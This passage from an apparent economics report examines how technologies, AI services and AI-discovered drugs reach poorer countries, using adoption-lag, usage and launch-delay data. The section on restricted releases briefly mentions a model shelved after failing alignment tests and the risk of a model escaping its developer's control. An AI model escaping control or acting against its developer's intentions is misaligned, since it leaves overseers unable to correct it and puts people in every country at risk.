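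These two trends have opposite effects on the offset. Suppose that the Western countries are the producers, that harm is proportional to income, and that the intensity index is a fair measure of benefit. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the combined effect of lag and intensity is an offset for non-Western countries of about 16 percent for a technology from 1820 and 22 percent for one from 1983. The later technology reached them almost four decades sooner relative to the West, but they used it so much less that the offset rose by only about 6 percentage points. If intensity had stayed at 55 percent, the offset would have reached 50 percent. If harm were instead equal for every person, all of these offsets would be lower, because the index already adjusts for the smaller economies of poor countries.

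The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* gives rounder figures for poorer countries, based partly on Comin and Mestieri's work. The steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 years and the internet 20. The internet figure is more than three times the average in the table, which covers only 42 countries, including rich ones, and measures the time until the technology first arrived. The 20 years probably includes some of the time the internet took to spread within poorer countries.

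### How much of the income gap this explains

Between 1820 and 2000, the ratio of average income in Western countries to average income elsewhere grew by a factor of 3.9. To see how much of this growth came from technology, Comin and Mestieri put the trends they had estimated in adoption lags and intensity of use into a model of economic growth. In the simulation, the ratio grew by a factor of 2.95, about three quarters of the actual increase. They had not used the history of the income gap to estimate the trends, so the model could easily have failed to reproduce it.

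Adoption lags mattered most in the nineteenth century, when non-Western countries waited decades longer for the machines of the Industrial Revolution. These lags account for half of the divergence the model produces in that century. Lags shortened in the twentieth century, which by itself would have brought incomes closer together, but the growing gap in intensity outweighed this effect. When Comin and Mestieri held intensity at its pre-industrial level, the modelled income ratio in 2000 was almost the same as in 1820.

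Higher income may cause greater technology use, rather than the reverse, since people in rich countries can afford more of everything. Comin and Mestieri try to remove this effect by assuming that demand for a technology grows in proportion to national income. They also estimate how demand responds to income from the long records of the United States, Britain and France, where demand grew faster than income. Intensity still diverged, by 0.44 percent a year instead of 0.50 percent. Income alone is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern, but a third factor, such as weak courts or political instability, could still be keeping both technology use and income low. If so, giving a country more technology would raise its income by less than the simulation suggests.

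### Why use stays low after a technology arrives

In the model, intensity is low when a technology is costly to use in a particular country or when few producers have found a use for it. Sources of high cost include taxes, restrictions that established industries obtain from governments, a lack of credit, and missing complements such as roads for cars. Comin and Mestieri also point to each producer's cost of learning to use a technology. They measure the combined effect of these obstacles and do not test which matter most, so the evidence on particular causes comes from narrower studies.

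Taxes have the most direct effect, because they raise the price. After Kenya removed its 16 percent value-added tax on mobile handsets in 2009, purchases rose by 200 percent, according to a study by Deloitte and the mobile operators' association GSMA, cited by the World Bank. Operators have an interest in lower taxes, and handsets were already getting cheaper, so the tax cut probably did not cause the whole increase. Independent research on Rwanda estimates that handset taxes reduced people's welfare by more than three times the revenue they raised.

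Missing complements can delay a technology as well as limit its use. WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?*, the opening chapter of the agency's 2026 report on diffusion, contrasts digital services with electric cars, which need charging points and a stronger power grid. Fink and colleagues put the average lag for electric cars at 37 years. But they measure from a 1973 General Motors prototype, so much of the lag passed before any country had an electric car that many people wanted to buy. The starting date matters for AI too, which could be dated from the first neural networks or from the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

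Firm size and skills also affect how much firms use a technology. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, an OECD study of 15 member countries, found that larger firms were more likely to use AI and other advanced digital tools, and that differences between industries did not explain this. A large firm can spread the cost of specialists and new software over more output. Education, computer skills and earlier investment in digital systems were also associated with higher use. If the same pattern holds in poorer countries, where small firms and informal work are more common, many businesses there will make little use of AI even when it is available.

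*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) examines whether workers in 35 European countries use generative AI more when their tasks suit it. In some countries they clearly do, but in Romania and Portugal the link is close to zero. The link is stronger in countries whose workplaces are already more digital, with a correlation of 0.88. Among countries at a similar digital level, it is stronger where more employers train their staff. These are correlations, so expanding training might not strengthen the link. All of these countries have had access to much the same AI tools, so the differences cannot be due to the tools arriving late.

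### The mobile phone as a counter-example

Mobile phones are the best-known case of a technology that poorer countries took up quickly. Many people got one without ever having had a landline. WIPO's *How Intensively Are New Technologies Used?* gives several reasons for the fast uptake: mobile networks don't need a wire to every building, handset prices fall quickly, designers build services for phones from the start, and each new user makes the network more useful to the others.

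Fink and colleagues repeated Comin and Mestieri's analysis with 31 technologies, adding electric cars, solar power and three generations of mobile network. Their overall averages are similar, with a lag of 41 years and an intensity of 53 percent, or 44 percent for developing economies alone. But for mobile networks, developing economies reached 110 percent of the intensity of advanced economies for 2G, which dates from 1991, 98 percent for 3G and 135 percent for 4G. The average lag fell from eight years for 2G to two for 4G. Fink and colleagues conclude that the long divergence in intensity may have begun to reverse.

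That conclusion depends on how the study measured use. For the three networks, the data count people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. A mast can cover a whole village where few people can afford a smartphone or a data plan. The same study puts average intensity at 43 percent for mobile phones, 44 percent for the internet and 50 percent for personal computers. The estimates are also sparse, since only 23 of the 110 countries with 2G data gave a precise and plausible result. The figures for 3G and 4G are better evidence that networks became widely available than that people in poor countries used them as much as people in rich ones.

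Mobile phones narrowed the gap. They arrived in 14 years, compared with 51 for fixed telephones, and their intensity of use is 43 percent of that in advanced economies, up from the 28 percent that Fink and colleagues found for fixed telephones. The gap remained large even though mobile phones needed no wires to the home and nearly everyone wanted them. Gaps in use are generally widest in Africa and narrowest in Asia, but they have become smaller for recent technologies in both regions and in Latin America.

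### What carries over to AI

Most of the reasons that past technologies reached some countries late do not apply to AI services that run over the internet. Within days of ChatGPT's release, people in virtually every country had tried it, according to WIPO. The American share of traffic to generative AI services fell from more than 70 percent at launch to about 25 percent a month later. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) fitted growth curves to the adoption of several technologies and found that language models had the smallest sideways shift and the fastest growth. Anthropic (2025), an AI developer, attributes the speed partly to people being able to use AI on devices they already have, by typing or speaking, without special training.

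Online delivery can also get new versions to people sooner. In Comin and Mestieri's model, the adoption lag is the age of the newest version in use, so a factory that installs twenty-year-old machinery is twenty years behind even if the machinery is new to the country. When a developer updates an online model, users in Lagos and Los Angeles can get the new version on the same day. This advantage lasts only as long as the developer offers the same model everywhere at a price people can afford. A country that relies on older free versions would lag again, though probably by months or a few years.

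None of this supplies electricity, schooling or well-run organisations. People use chatbots more in countries with better infrastructure, more education and stronger institutions, even after allowing for income, according to research that the World Bank cites. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that early use of AI ranges from more than half of working-age people in a few countries to under 10 percent in many poorer ones. Some of that gap will close as AI spreads, since every technology starts out concentrated in a few places, but history gives little reason to expect all of it to close.

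AI may also need training data in the local language, which earlier technologies such as tractors did not. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* finds mostly weak correlations between measures of development, such as literacy and internet speed, and the AI resources available in different languages, such as datasets. A country could therefore build power lines and schools, and AI could still work poorly in the languages its people speak.

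WIPO is more hopeful. It suggests that generative AI may follow 3G and 4G towards equal use, because it too relies on existing networks. Several middle-income countries, including India, Brazil and Indonesia, already use it far more than their income would predict, which is relevant because intensity compares use with the size of the economy. But WIPO also notes that nobody yet has the long-run data to estimate AI's intensity. The comparison with 3G and 4G also has the weakness already described, that they converged in coverage. The equivalent for AI is being able to open a chatbot, which most people with an internet connection can already do. The records of the internet and the mobile phone are a better guide to how much people will use AI.

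Heavy personal use may not bring large economic gains either. A student who asks a chatbot for homework help adds as much to the traffic figures as a manufacturer that uses one to redesign its production line. The manufacturer may also have to reorganise its work and retrain its staff, which took years with earlier technologies. Other benefits of AI require more than internet access. Robots have to be shipped across borders, and national regulators have to approve new medicines before patients can take them.

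Suppose AI services reach every country at once. If each unit of use brings the same benefit everywhere and harm is proportional to income, the offset for non-Western countries equals their intensity of use. That offset would be 24 percent if AI followed Comin and Mestieri's trend for a technology from 1983, and 44 percent if it matched the developing-country average that Fink and colleagues estimate. For a full offset, each unit of use would have to do about four times as much good abroad as at home in the first case, and a little over twice as much in the second. That is plausible for medical advice in a district without a doctor, but less so for office software, because an hour saved is worth less where wages are lower.

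## How fast AI tools are spreading and what limits access

Chatbots reached most countries almost at once. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within six months half of its traffic came from middle-income countries, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*.

Low- and middle-income countries generated half the ChatGPT traffic, but they have about 6.8 billion people, compared with about 1.4 billion in high-income countries. The average person in a high-income country therefore still generated more than four times as much traffic as the average person elsewhere.

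Data from 2025 show how much use varied once the tool was available. The first column of figures below comes from the World Bank, and the second from *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026).

| Countries by income | Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT, April 2025 | Visits to ChatGPT per internet user, May 2025 (high-income = 100) |
|---|---|---|
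| High | nearly 25% | 100 |
| Upper-middle | 5.8% | about 33 |
| Lower-middle | 4.7% | about 12 |
| Low | 0.7% | about 2 |

Both columns leave out people who are offline, so the gap between whole populations was even wider. But they also cover only one product, and its maker, OpenAI, has little presence in China, where other companies dominate. This makes the upper-middle-income group look less active than it was.

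### A wider gap and a steady ratio

Microsoft publishes a broader and more recent count, covering many AI services in 147 economies (MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) describes its latest release). It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. The Global North here means wealthy industrial countries, and the Global South means developing countries. The table's first three rows come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The last comes from *Microsoft Reports Continued Growth in Global Gen AI Use* (2026), an account of the next edition by the Thai news agency InfoQuest.

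| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) called this a widening divide. The gap is widening in percentage points, but the ratio between the two adoption rates has hardly changed. Microsoft reported that adoption grew more than twice as fast in the North as in the South in early 2026, based on rises of 2.8 and 1.3 points. Relative to each group's starting level, adoption grew by 11 percent in the North and 9 percent in the South. In the following quarter, the South's proportional growth was slightly faster, though the gap in points still widened.

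The ratio of the South's usage rate to the North's matters more for the offset than the gap in percentage points. If every user gains equally, the average person in the South now gets 56 percent of the benefit that the average person in the North gets, down from 57 percent a year earlier. Over the year, the North added 5.9 users per hundred people and the South added 3.1, or 53 percent as many, so recent growth has favoured the North a little more than past growth did.

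At last year's pace, the South would need about four years to reach the North's current level, which is short by historical standards but long for a service that arrived within months. If the South merely started late, the North-to-South ratio should shrink over time, as it does in Comin and Mestieri's curves, whereas a lasting difference in intensity would keep it flat. The ratio has been flat so far, but four readings are too few to show which explanation is right.

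The United States ranked 21st in generative AI use in the second quarter of 2026, with 33.0 percent of working-age people using it, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home's *Microsoft Report* (2026). The share was close to 50 percent in Ireland, France and Norway and 73.3 percent in the United Arab Emirates. By this measure, the average working-age person in France benefits about one and a half times as much as the average American, even though France does not host the leading developers.

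Lower AI use in poorer countries pulls the foreign average well below the American level. Worldwide, 18.8 percent of working-age people used AI. If the United States has about the same share of the world's working-age population as of its total population, the figure for the rest of the world was about 18 percent. If harm were equal for every person and gains were equal for every user, the offset would be about 55 percent. This estimate reflects current AI use, and the benefits of a new frontier model could be distributed quite differently.

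### How solid the figures are

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft paper, estimates how many people use AI in each country, though the company cannot observe most of the people it counts. The paper starts with the share of Windows users who visit any of 19 AI services, such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the Russian chatbot GigaChat, among those who let Microsoft collect diagnostic data. It multiplies that share by a factor for how common computers and tablets are in the country, then adds an estimate for phones.

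Suppose 40 percent of a country's Windows users visit AI services and the factor for device ownership is 0.3. The desktop share is then 12 percent of working-age people. If the country's mobile web traffic is one and a half times its desktop traffic, the method assumes the same ratio for AI use, which gives a mobile share of 18 percent. It then subtracts about 2 percentage points for people who use both, leaving 28 percent. More than half of that total comes from the assumption about phones, and the estimate depends on it most where people mostly go online by phone, as in much of Africa and South Asia.

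Other adjustments blur differences between countries. Where unusually many people refuse to share data, as in parts of Europe, Microsoft mixes the national figure with the global average. Where it has too little data, it uses a regional average. Nigeria, Ghana and Niger are all listed at 8.71 percent for this reason, so the series contains almost no information specific to Nigeria, Africa's most populous country. The trend is probably more reliable than the level, because most of these adjustments affect every period similarly.

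Estimates conflict on how widely people in poor countries use AI once they are online. Misra and colleagues looked at the 15 economies with the lowest internet access among those with enough data. On average, 23 percent of connected people there used AI, compared with 20 percent in the other economies. They conclude that the main barrier is access, and that demand is strong once people are connected. The World Bank's figure for internet users in low-income countries is 0.7 percent, which suggests that few people there use AI even when they are connected.

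Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of countries. Misra and colleagues' group includes Pakistan, Zambia, Guatemala and Côte d'Ivoire, but leaves out most of the poorest countries for lack of data. The figures also differ because the World Bank counts only ChatGPT. But Microsoft's method can overstate use among connected people where few are online, because it divides an uncertain national estimate by a small number. In Chad, where the estimate is a regional average, the method implies that 51 percent of connected people use AI, more than in Norway. The true figure for low-income countries is probably much closer to the World Bank's, but the enthusiasm may well be real in places such as Pakistan, which, like Nepal, ranks high in Google searches for ChatGPT.

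AI companies' own records also show much heavier use in rich countries. The Anthropic Economic Index divides each country's share of the use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, by its share of the working-age population in the countries Anthropic serves. In the September 2025 edition, the United States scored 3.62 and India 0.27. Mahler and colleagues put the typical difference between high-income and poorer countries at a factor of ten. Claude is popular with programmers, so its use is probably more concentrated in rich countries than chatbot use in general.

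More encouragingly, OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* (2025) reported that by May 2025 adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. Fast growth from a very low base can still add few users. If it lasted several years, it would narrow the ratio of adoption between richer and poorer countries, but Microsoft's series does not yet show any narrowing.

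### From trying a chatbot to using AI in production

Roughly two thirds of the AI users Microsoft counted live in the Global South, because most of the world's people live there. A count of users can't measure how much of this use changes what an economy produces, though surveys of firms come closer.

In India, 23 percent of formal firms use some form of AI, compared with 43 percent in the United States, and the gap is wider for advanced uses, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* (2026). The gap is smaller for simple tools. In a World Bank survey of India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, about a fifth of firms with 5 to 19 workers used AI chatbots in their operations, compared with a quarter in the United States. The American sample had only 392 firms of all sizes, so a difference of five points could easily be due to chance.

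These surveys leave out most working people in poor countries because they cover only registered firms with at least five employees, in manufacturing, construction and services. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90 percent of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. Many of them farm. Even in the firms the World Bank surveyed in developing countries, only about three in ten workers used a computer every day. Firms that did not use AI mostly blamed a lack of information and the cost.

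AI use in middle-income countries is also concentrated in a few occupations. Mahler and colleagues report that technology workers and teachers account for nearly three quarters of it, whereas use in high-income countries is spread across many more kinds of work. This may be an early stage of adoption, since technology workers were also the first to use AI in high-income countries and other occupations followed.

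Some of those early users are close to the frontier. The World Bank reports that AI-related activity on GitHub, a code-sharing site, is only slightly lower in middle-income countries than in high-income ones. Programming is also where AI has moved furthest beyond conversation. Microsoft counted 2.3 million code contributions involving AI agents in March 2026, up from 83,000 in May 2025. As agents that carry out long tasks provide more of AI's value, the number of people who have tried a chatbot will be a poorer guide to who benefits.

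### Falling prices and open models

Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, 2026). In January 2025, a model that scored 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a model with the same score cost 0.04 cents a question.

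At that rate, income differences delay access less than one might expect. Output per person in the United States is about eight times the average for the rest of the world, and an eightfold fall in price takes about ten months. After that, a given capability costs the average person elsewhere the same share of income as it first cost the average American. For Malawi, where Misra and colleagues list output per person at about $600, the wait would be about two years. These calculations apply to a fixed level of performance, so someone who always wants the newest model still has to pay its price at release.

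Open-weight models also limit how long a company can keep a capability expensive or exclusive. In 2025 the best of them were about a year behind the best closed models. By December 2026 the gap was about three months, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which compares the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Developers also have stronger models they have not released, so the gap with the best existing models is larger.

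A three-month wait matters little for most benefits, since at a discount rate of 3 percent a year it lowers their present value by less than 1 percent. A larger obstacle is that the strongest open-weight models need powerful servers. A ministry or a start-up can rent these abroad, but that costs more than downloading the model.

China is the clearest example of how a free, locally available model can increase AI use. Misra and colleagues estimate that the share of working-age people in China using AI rose from 8 percent to 20 percent within months of DeepSeek releasing its chatbot in January 2025. Microsoft's data for China are incomplete, but the rise is too large to dismiss as noise. The American share stayed at around 25 percent over the same period, which suggests the model mainly brought in people existing services had not reached.

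Developers can also adapt AI to weak infrastructure. The World Bank uses the term "small AI" for low-cost tools that do one task and work on basic phones or over poor connections. Some run entirely on the phone. Others keep a large model in a data centre and let people reach it by voice call or text message, so they work on basic phones, which many more people in poor countries own than smartphones.

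### Electricity, internet and language

Cheap models do not help people who cannot get online. Microsoft gives figures for each thing that a person needs before using AI:

| Share of people | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Use the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Have basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Use generative AI (first quarter of 2026) | 27.5% | 15.4% |

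Internet access accounts for a good part of the difference in AI use between the North and the South. About 31 percent of internet users in the North and 23 percent in the South use AI. If internet use in the South rose to the Northern level and the new users took up AI at the same rate as existing ones, 21 percent of people there would use it, which would close a little under half of the gap. Misra and colleagues concede that the people who come online last tend to be poorer and have less schooling, so even this estimate may be optimistic.

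Conditions in the poorest countries are much worse than the Southern averages suggest. Less than 5 percent of people in low-income countries used basic digital services such as email and web search in 2023, according to Mahler and colleagues. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) estimates that nearly four billion people lack something they need to use AI. About 900 million Africans are offline.

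The cost of data is the obstacle for many people who have coverage. In low-income countries, a five-gigabyte mobile package costs more than 15 percent of the average person's total budget. Households there spend around 60 percent on food, so the package would take more than a third of what remains. Even a free chatbot can therefore be too expensive to use, and a further 13-fold fall in the price of AI would not make data cheaper. Text uses little data, though, so the cost is lower for someone who needs only short written answers.

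Language also limits use. English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses and an even larger share of the good text that developers use to train models. The Microsoft report found that in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, AI use is lower than income and internet access would predict.

Better frontier models have already reduced this barrier for some languages. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 70 percent on a general-knowledge test in English and 50 percent in Japanese. In 2025, GPT-5 scored 85 percent in English and 87 percent in Japanese on a harder test. Microsoft links the improvement to rising use in Japan and South Korea. South Korea's usage share rose from 25.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to 40.6 percent a year later, and it surged after the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean.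 Image tools, national policies and fashion may explain part of the rise.

The Asian figures are some of the best evidence that a new frontier model can bring additional benefits abroad. A country that had electricity, internet and skills, but lacked a model that worked well in its language, gained as soon as someone built one. The gain is likely to be smaller where electricity, internet or skills are also missing. Models' test scores have improved in Swahili and Yoruba, but many speakers of those languages have no affordable internet connection.

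### Export controls and regional bans

Governments and companies also limit access on purpose. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip sales to most other countries, with exemptions for close allies. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before it took effect.

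Chip controls do little to stop individuals from using AI, because a person in Nairobi can use a chatbot that runs in Virginia. They matter more to a country that wants its own data centres to keep sensitive records at home or avoid relying on a foreign supplier. Few countries have much data-centre capacity to begin with. The United States and China host 86 percent of the world's total, by Microsoft's count. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18 percent of the world's people but 0.6 percent of the capacity, and only 5 percent of its data centres are ready for AI, according to the World Bank.

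Chip controls aimed at China may also affect other countries. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, so if a chip shortage slows those companies, users elsewhere will get free models later. The delay would also slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, so the net effect on recipient countries could be good or bad.

Political ties increasingly influence who can buy which AI technology. The World Bank points out that the countries that signed the Pax Silica Declaration, an American-led agreement on the AI supply chain, have strong defence and trade links with the United States. Most low-income countries have less to offer in such agreements, though some produce minerals that chip makers need.

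Companies also set their own geographic limits. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, among other places. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve.

The effect of these bans appears to depend on what alternatives people have. Russia's output per person is about the same as Mexico's and Argentina's, but in the first half of 2025, 7.6 percent of working-age Russians used AI, compared with 16.7 percent of Mexicans and 17.8 percent of Argentines, according to data from Misra and colleagues. Belarus was similarly far behind Peru. The Russian data are incomplete, and war and sanctions have cut the country off in other ways, so the bans are only one possible cause. In China, where people had good domestic models, use was about normal for the country's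 income. AI use in Iran, Belarus and Russia has since grown from low levels at some of the fastest rates in Microsoft's series.

### Restricted releases

In 2026 developers began withholding some of their strongest models from the public worldwide. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon topped a leading AI performance index in October, when only selected users had access to it (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

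When a developer withholds a model from everyone, Americans and foreigners both have to wait, so the ratio between their benefits doesn't change, and the risk to both may fall. Releasing the model only to selected users leaves out every country that has none of them. Countries with large technology companies or close ties to the developer are the most likely to be included.

Refusing a country access to a model reduces the benefit it gets but doesn't protect it from all of the model's risks. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal, for example, happened before there was any question of who could buy the model. A country without access could also be harmed by a model that escaped its developer's control or was stolen.

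Refusing a country access to a model can still be in that country's interest. Each additional user is another possible attacker, and attacks can cross borders, so people in the refused country are safer if few people can use the model. They are worse off only if the benefits they lose outweigh the added protection.

How much is lost through late access depends on how long the benefit lasts. A tool that will be useful for decades loses little value if it arrives six months late, but a head start in cybersecurity loses much more. If a new model can find flaws in software, organisations with early access can repair their systems before attackers get a similar tool. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) suggests that this head start lasts about six or seven months. A bank without early access would get the repairs that large software companies make to their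 products, but no help with software it wrote itself. By the time it could use such a model, attackers could use one too. Including defenders from more countries in restricted releases would therefore increase the benefit abroad at little extra risk, provided that the developer could trust them to keep the model secure.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Most countries will keep using models that someone else controls. Five American technology companies plan to spend about $775 billion on AI infrastructure and other capital projects in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output, according to the World Bank. Few governments can compete with that spending. The World Bank advises developing countries to adopt existing tools first, then adapt them to local needs, and build frontier models only much later, if at all.

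Countries have good reason to build on foreign models, since doing so gives them the results of billions of dollars of research without paying for it. Southeast Asian developers adapted existing models to make SEA-LION, which sometimes does better in local languages than the largest global systems. A few developers, such as India's Sarvam AI and the African company Lelapa AI, have trained smaller models from scratch. Lelapa's InkubaLM covers five African languages.

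A supplier can raise prices, change a model or leave, and a foreign government can order it to do so. Competition among suppliers offers some protection. So do open-weight models, since nobody can take back a copy that a country has already downloaded. A hospital or tax office that runs such a copy can keep using it if the supplier leaves.

That insurance may become harder to get. The share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020, according to the World Bank, although the best open models have caught up with closed ones. The supply of strong open models now depends heavily on a few Chinese companies, which could stop publishing them for commercial reasons or because Beijing told them to. The countries with the least bargaining power have also planned the least. More than 80 countries had published national AI strategies by mid-2026, but Rwanda was the only one of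 the 25 low-income countries to have done so.

A country that lost its foreign suppliers could keep running the models it had downloaded, and most of its services would work as well as before. But it would stop getting better models for defending its networks, while attackers in other countries kept getting better ones.

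## How AI-aided medicines reach patients in other countries

A person in Lagos can open a new chatbot on the day of its release, but a new medicine takes much longer to get there. A company has to find a molecule, test it in people and persuade a regulator to approve it. Then, in each further country, someone has to register the medicine, settle the price and patent terms, buy it and deliver it to clinics. AI has so far saved time mainly in discovery, which happens only once for the whole world. The extra wait in poor countries comes from the later stages, which are repeated in each country.

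### From discovery to the first approval

*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites an estimate that developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion. Researchers look for a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, and then for a molecule that acts on it. Without AI, chemists may make and test thousands of molecules over several years. A model that predicts which molecules are likely to work lets them make far fewer.

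Trials in people have three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people over several months. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, in up to several hundred patients for up to two years. Phase 3 compares the drug with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients, which takes one to four years. About 70 percent of drugs pass phase 1, 33 percent pass phase 2 and 25 to 30 percent pass phase 3, according to figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. At those rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter trials pass all three phases.

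There is little evidence that AI makes trials much shorter. It may help to find suitable patients and analyse results, but a trial that follows patients for a year still takes a year. AI could help more by reducing failures. If it doubled the share of drugs that pass phase 2, twice as many would reach phase 3, though none would get there sooner. The extra drugs would probably reach patients at home and abroad in the same proportions as earlier ones, so the benefit ratio would stay the same.

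The regulator's review comes last. The FDA aims to finish an ordinary review in about ten months and a priority review in six, so even an instant review would save a year at most.

### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, Takeda's pill for the skin disease psoriasis. In June it did better than an approved competitor in a direct comparison, as Gardner (2026) reported in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, and the FDA should decide on it in early 2027. It is debatable whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, because Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and there is no agreed standard for calling a drug AI-discovered.

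Rentosertib has a better claim, because AI helped find the drug's target and design the molecule. It is being tested as a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that often kills within a few years. In a phase 2a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. IntuitionLabs, a company that sells AI services to drug makers, quotes these figures from the journal *Nature Medicine*. The trial was too small and too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer. In September 2026 the drug's developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), announced that it had dosed the first patient in a phase 3 trial.

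The company has said it took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for safety tests. It began phase 1 in early 2022, so the trials have already taken about three times as long as discovery, and the largest one has just started.

Few other AI drugs have come this far. IntuitionLabs also reports a count presented at a 2026 cancer conference, in which 117 AI-enabled drugs had entered human trials, 60 had completed phase 1 and eight had completed phase 2. AI drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1, according to Bilodeau, but the advantage may not last. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, which chemistry models can help predict. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and success there depends on how well researchers understand the disease. An AI-identified drug from Verge Genomics for ALS, a fatal nerve disease,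 did not get past an early trial. Any benefit from AI-designed drugs, at home or abroad, is still a forecast.

### How long new drugs take to reach other countries

The cholesterol drug lovastatin went on sale in Egypt in 1999, twelve years after its approval in the United States. Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman showed in *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs* (2016) that such delays were common. They tracked 642 drugs that first went on sale between 1983 and 2002, in up to 76 countries. They counted a drug as launched in a country when its active ingredient first appeared there, whether as a brand or a generic copy.

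The average high-income country had a quarter of the drugs after two years, and the average low-income country had a quarter after nine. Across all countries, only 41 percent of the possible launches had happened after ten years, and fewer than half after twenty. For drugs that the FDA had approved, the ten-year figure was 54 percent. Some of the missing launches mattered little, because a better drug had appeared or because few people in the country had the disease.

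Wouters and Kuha (2024), in *Low- and middle-income countries experienced delays accessing new essential medicines, 1982–2024*, studied 119 drugs on the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines. The median wait after a drug's first launch anywhere was 2.7 years in high-income countries, 4.5 in upper-middle-income, 6.9 in lower-middle-income and 8.0 in low-income countries. These figures probably understate the wait for new drugs in general, since the list includes only drugs that have proved valuable. At a discount rate of 3 percent, an eight-year wait lowers the present value of a drug by about 21 percent.

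Taking part in a drug's trials does not guarantee access to the drug either. OrthoAtlanta's *Drugs Rarely Become Available In Lower-Income Countries Where They're Tested, Study Says* describes a study of 172 FDA-approved drugs tested in nearly 90 countries. Only 24 percent were available to patients in the countries outside the United States where they were tested.

Part of the delay is administrative. *Extent and causes of the collapse in the registration of innovative medications*, a study of Lebanon, lists slow regulation and a shortage of qualified regulators among the causes, along with pricing policies and markets that do not attract companies. AI could help write, translate and check applications, which might save months where a regulator has a backlog, but it cannot help where no company has applied.

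In 30 European markets, the average launch delay fell from 38 months in 2000 to 12 months in 2017, according to *Changes in launch delay and availability of pharmaceuticals in 30 European markets*. But most of those countries are fairly rich, and the European Union can approve a drug for all its members at once. Poor countries have neither advantage. The gap between richer and poorer countries in Wouters and Kuha's data hardly changed over four decades, according to Healthcare Economist's *How long does it take for new pharmaceuticals to reach* (2024).

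### Patents and price controls

A company launches a drug in a country if it expects the profits there to cover the cost of getting approval, setting up distribution and informing doctors. Cockburn and colleagues estimated how government policy affects that decision. Their statistical model estimates the chance that a drug not yet sold in a country will launch there in the next period, allowing for the country's population, its income and the type of drug.

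Long patents on the molecule itself shortened the launch lag by about 55 percent compared with no patents. Strict price controls lengthened it by about 25 percent, or by more than 80 percent in a version of the model meant to adjust for other differences between countries with and without controls. Policy had about the same effects in poorer countries as in rich ones. The chance of a launch also fell over time, so a drug that was not launched early in a country was often never launched there.

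An earlier launch is little use to patients who cannot afford the drug, and a patent lets the seller charge more. India long refused patents on drug molecules. The review *Impacts of intellectual property provisions in trade treaties on access to medicine* cites a median launch lag there of 4.5 to 5 years between 2000 and 2009, compared with about a year in Germany. But more than half of the drugs newly available in India had several manufacturers within a year, and this competition pushed prices down.

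Most countries have since adopted 20-year patents, although the poorest still have an exemption for medicines. If patents speed up launches as much as Cockburn and colleagues estimated, lower-middle-income countries should have been catching up. The steady gap in the newer data suggests that the effect was smaller than they estimated, or that something else cancelled it out. One possibility is market size, which they also found strongly affects the speed of launch. AI does not enlarge the market for a drug in a country where few people can pay for it.

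### HIV drugs and COVID-19 vaccines

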